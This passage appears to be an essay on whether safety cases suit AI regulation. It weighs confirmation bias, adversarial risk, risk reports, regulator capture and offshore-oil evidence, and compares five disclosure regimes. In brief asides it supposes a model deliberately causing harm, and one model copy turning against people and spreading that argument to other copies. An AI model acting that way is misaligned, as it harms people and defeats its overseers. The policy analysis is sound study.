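Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the best-known criticism of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She worries about confirmation bias. People who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of the bias.

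Peter Wilkinson, a former British regulator who worked on the offshore safety case regime after Piper Alpha, reviewed *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agrees that the bias matters, and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on a regulator who challenges the case. Leveson also objects that it is difficult to provide evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson replies that fixed rules have the same problem, since whoever writes them is in effect telling companies that following the rules will make them safe.

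Leveson has suggested that a regulator who reads the company's argument may slip into the company's way of thinking. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't then suffer from the same bias "in spades". It's a fair question, because their job also involves reading a manufacturer's evidence. But they may be biased too, and the aircraft may be safe for other reasons.

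Leveson is right about how to search for problems, but her approach would make a poor rule for deciding on a release. Suppose a team trying to expose a model's dangerous ability would succeed 60% of the time. If the company releases every model that the team fails to prove dangerous, it will release 40% of such models. If the company must instead show that the model is safe, a reviewer can ask how likely the team was to find such an ability and reject 60% as too low. The company needs people who try to prove the model unsafe, and then needs to argue that they would probably have succeeded if it were.

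### Adversaries instead of faulty parts

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that safety engineering is the right field to copy. In his view, engineers of aircraft and reactors mostly struggle with complexity. They understand and can test each part, but they have to show that a great many parts together will rarely fail in normal use. An AI system may have few parts, one of which nobody understands, and the main worry is that a user or the model itself will deliberately cause harm. Another participant in the online discussion of his argument thought a better comparison was how organisations protect themselves against disloyal employees.

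A test result is weaker evidence of security against attackers than of safety from accidents, because attackers will look for whichever route the developer failed to test. If 99 of 100 routes are closed, an accident may be rare, but a determined attacker will use the hundredth. Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to learn more from safety engineering, acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cite work on the practical difficulty of moving from one to the other.

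One reply to Shlegeris is that researchers don't yet know enough to write strong safety cases for powerful AI, and that gaining this knowledge is much of the purpose of alignment research. On this view, a developer that can't write a convincing case has learned something important about its model. Another reply is that a company that had to demonstrate low risk before release would have a good reason to pay for safety research, even if AI were nothing like an aircraft.

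Both replies are good, but they defend the requirement rather than the analogy. Shlegeris's point greatly weakens the argument that safety cases will work for AI because nuclear operators have used them for decades. It also counts against borrowing methods that average over random failures. But it doesn't count against writing down a claim and everything the claim depends on, which is at least as useful against an adversary. Alternatives to safety cases have to cope with adversaries too, and a fixed list of tests is particularly vulnerable because anyone can read it and look for what it leaves out.

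### What it does to researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He expects this to be worse at AI companies because they would probably go ahead even if they couldn't make a good case, and would want whatever they published to look as favourable as possible.

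He would have companies publish risk reports instead. These would cover incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with staff and any risk that the evidence can't rule out. A report should contain all the important information an outsider would need to estimate the risk, but it wouldn't have to state how high the risk is. Experts with no financial tie to the company would review the report and comment on anything the company removed before publication. Ideally, people from outside the company would write the report as well as review it.

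Greenblatt gives the main counterargument himself. Evidence about a new model will often be thin, and the developer can avoid looking for more. If the developer has the burden of proof, the public conclusion is that it can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Without that burden, the public conclusion from the same evidence is that nobody has found a compelling sign of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

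He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones. He also doubts that hearing "your safety case is poor" would alarm anyone enough to stop a release. He therefore wants companies to say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. They might also include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risk throughout a project, and the case sets that evidence out. Writing a case may also make people think harder. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of one of the founding papers, says it made him take rare failures more seriously. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people after meeting an unusual argument, then repeat the argument to the other copies. Tests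 could easily miss something that rare. Even so, Clymer now prefers risk reports in the near term, because they take less work and are easier to get adopted.

Nobody has measured the effect on researchers in either direction. Greenblatt's concern seems right for the people whose launch depends on the case. A safety case is only for show unless failure has consequences, but if failure would stop a release worth billions, the writers face far more pressure to make the case succeed. Writers of a risk report avoid some of that pressure, but only because less depends on the report.

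The format does not remove the bias either. METR criticised a weak staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Greenblatt expects to find that kind of evidence in a bad safety case.

### Whatever satisfies the regulator

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that requiring safety cases gives the regulator who judges them a lot of power. Laws can range from listing what AI companies must do, which the regulator then checks, to requiring an adequate safety case, which in practice means anything that satisfies the regulator. If the regulator doesn't take the worst threats seriously, a case that ignores them will pass. Ministers can also pressure the regulator to approve a model in the national interest.

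People made a similar complaint about offshore oil. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt an approach like Britain's. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* called the British model "essentially self-regulatory" because it left the difficult work to the oil companies.

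One objection to Ngo's argument is that companies can pressure any regulator. He replies that they have less to gain from doing so once a legislature has fixed the rules. That is true, but companies can pressure the legislature before it fixes them. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the act took effect.

Fixed rules also give lawyers more to argue about. Hopkins describes an $87 million fine that American officials proposed for BP after an explosion at its Texas City refinery, partly over the performance of its relief valves. BP replied that the relevant standard was only a recommended practice. British law gives operators a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so under it BP would have had to argue about whether better valves were worth fitting.

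Discretion can also work against the company. According to the Hazards Forum, some operators now take "as low as reasonably practicable" to mean as low as the regulator will permit. Inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and only the operator suffers if it guesses wrong, so it often does more than the law requires.

Capture is still a serious objection for AI, because judging a case takes scarce expertise. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and found that many had poorly defined standards for accepting a case, which makes the work harder for regulators who are already short of staff. It mentions one author who opposed safety cases for the American petrochemical industry because the industry's regulator lacked the resources. An AI regulator would have to hire from a small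 pool of people whom AI companies pay extremely well.

Governments can require safety cases and still limit the regulator's discretion. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes detailed principles for what a case should contain. An AI regulator could do the same, publish its reasons for each acceptance, and set a few requirements that no argument can override, such as a ban on releasing the weights of a model above a certain threshold. A determined minister could still get around these measures, but the public could at least see what the regulator had chosen to overlook.

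### Too late to matter

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have become too much like arguments written just before launch, which can't change how the developer built the model. They want a single argument that starts before training and continues until the company retires the model. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, since a choice made in one stage can create a problem in another.

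In one sketch of how this might work, the developer of a model that could help with weapons first records that it can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data. It then trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, finds that the model still answers some, and adds another round of safety training. A named person has to accept whatever risk remains, including side effects, because training on human feedback can also make a model tell users what they want to hear.

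*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, argues that some criticisms of safety cases rest on the false premise that companies write them only at the end of development. That premise fairly describes much of the early work on AI safety cases, which was about deployment, though it may be false for aircraft and reactors.

Starting early is also difficult, as British oil companies found in the 1990s. They had to submit a safety case for a new platform while they were still designing it. After reading the first 13, the Health and Safety Executive concluded that the companies needed to balance detail and timing better. A company that submits early can still change the design easily but has little to report, and by the time it has the details, the design is hard to change. This trade-off is harder for AI developers because they don't know what a model can do until they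 have trained it.

The objection is right about the habit of starting safety cases at launch, and OpenAI's 2026 rule on documentation for training runs partly answers it. But careful development can't replace the tests, because the developer still has to find out what the training produced. The early part of an AI safety case should mostly consist of promises that are easy to check later: which threats the developer will test for, what score would stop the release, and who will decide.

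### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

These arguments matter more because there is no good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. They found that industries adopted safety cases because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down, not because anyone had shown that safety cases worked. Airliners have extremely few accidents, although regulators don't require a safety case to certify them.

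The most detailed figures come from the Health and Safety Executive's 1995 evaluation of the offshore rules. Its staff compared the estimated risk before and after the companies' planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

The 70% figure comes from estimates in the safety cases, not counts of actual deaths, so it is too optimistic if the companies' calculations were. The regulator had not chosen the 13 installations at random. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, which leaves an estimated reduction of only about half a death a year across the other ten. The companies also had many other reasons to improve after the Piper Alpha disaster, and the regulator said the new rules were unlikely to be the only cause.

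The same evaluation has better evidence about how the rules might work. By March 1995 the regulator had raised 13 problems that companies had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, some companies installed new equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes. Of 21 companies in a survey, nine said that the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report on the disaster. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. That confidence could be misplaced, as confidence in the Nimrod was, but the list of problems suggests that a regulator who reads the cases closely finds things to fix. By the end of 1995 the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the rules.

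Later attempts to measure the effect found even less. Hopkins describes a 2006 study for the same regulator, the HSE, which found "no direct evidence" that the equivalent rules for onshore chemical plants had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they wouldn't expect to see any, because such accidents are so rare. When the HSE tried to compare another offshore scheme with the certificates that scheme replaced, it had too little cost data and couldn't separate the scheme's effects from other factors.

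The effect of safety cases on disaster rates is hard to measure, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has one major industrial disaster every 20 years on average, and that requiring safety cases would halve that rate if the rules work. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 37% if the rules have no effect and about 61% if they work. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only 1.6 times as likely if the rules work, which is very weak evidence after such a long wait.

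Comparisons between countries have more data but other problems. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon noted that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, and thought regulation was the most likely explanation. But most such deaths come from everyday accidents such as falls, which Wilkinson warns are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. In December 2009, long after Britain's rules took effect, the crew of a North Sea rig narrowly averted a major blowout. OEDigital's *Sedco 711* calls the incident "eerily similar" to the one that destroyed Deepwater Horizon a few months later.

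The evidence that safety cases do harm is no better. Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says the published North Sea figures don't support it. Those figures begin in the late 1990s, some years after the rules came in, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after the change.

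The remaining evidence is expert opinion, which is mostly favourable. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But many of the experts built or ran the regimes they praise, and a company that has spent millions on a safety case has a reason to think the money was well spent.

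Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, call the evidence for them weak but point out that hardly any safety practice has better evidence. They would ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, in which settings and by what steps, instead of asking whether safety cases work. For AI, the most important step is making sure that the people deciding on a release learn about the defeaters in time.

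### Where a doubt can hide

Suppose an engineer notices a week before launch that a tool failed in a third of the hacking tests, so the model's low score may be wrong. Checking would take two weeks, and her manager would rather not know. Whether the company investigates her doubt depends on what the law requires it to produce.

| Requirement | What the company must produce | What happens to the doubt |
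|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Proof that it ran certain tests and that the scores were low enough | The company can leave it out, unless the rules happen to cover failed tools |
| Risk report | The evidence for and against serious risk | It belongs in the report, but readers may not notice if it is missing |
| Safety case | An argument that the model is safe enough | The company has to claim that the tests drew out the model's best performance, which a reviewer can challenge. The writers will be tempted to call the doubt refuted |
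| Safety case inside a risk report | The argument, with criticism by other people | The critics can compare the claim about the tests with the test records |
| Licence | Whatever the licensing body asks for | Officials can demand the records and punish concealment, but the public may never hear about it |

Fixed rules do worst here, because the company can obey them all and still have a worthless test score. They work better when the systems are alike and change slowly. Wilkinson makes this point about the rules for American nuclear submarines, which Leveson had held up as a successful alternative to safety cases. One organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, so it can write good rules for all of them. Frontier developers are also few, but their models and tests change within months. Rules are still the best way to impose simple duties, such as keeping every test record and reporting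 incidents. Those duties make doubts harder to hide under any of the other arrangements.

The choice between a risk report and a safety case is closer. The writers of a risk report have less reason to leave out the engineer's doubt, since the report can include bad news and still serve its purpose. But if they do leave it out, the omission won't be obvious in a 300-page collection of evidence. Such an omission is easier to find in a safety case. A reviewer who reaches the claim that the testers got the model's best performance will ask how they know, and the company then has to disclose the failed tool or mislead the reviewer about a specific fact.

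Putting the safety case inside a risk report combines these advantages, provided that different people write the two parts and the critics can see the test records. It takes more work than either document alone, and it fails if the engineer tells only her manager about a problem. A company can reduce that risk by letting staff add defeaters to the register without a manager's approval. For models that might have dangerous capabilities, this seems the best of the five requirements to start with, because it keeps the burden of proof on the developer and makes someone outside the launch team responsible for looking for problems.

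Licensing gives an outsider the power to refuse a release, which required documents alone don't. It doesn't by itself make doubts easier to find, because officials learn only what they ask for. A licensing body would miss the engineer's doubt if it relied on fixed tests, but would have a good chance of catching it if it required a safety case with independent criticism. Ngo's worry also applies in full to licensing. A government without enough expert staff would do better to start by requiring the documents and publishing them, and take the power to refuse releases once it has people who can tell a good case from a bad one.

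This ranking is based on argument, since nobody has compared the five approaches on the same model. Researchers could do so without waiting for a disaster. They could take the real test records for an older model, plant several serious faults in them, and have some teams write safety cases from the records while others write risk reports or fill in a checklist. Reviewers who didn't know about the faults would then decide whether to release the model. The researchers would count how many faults each group of reviewers found and how often they approved the release anyway. The study would take a few months.
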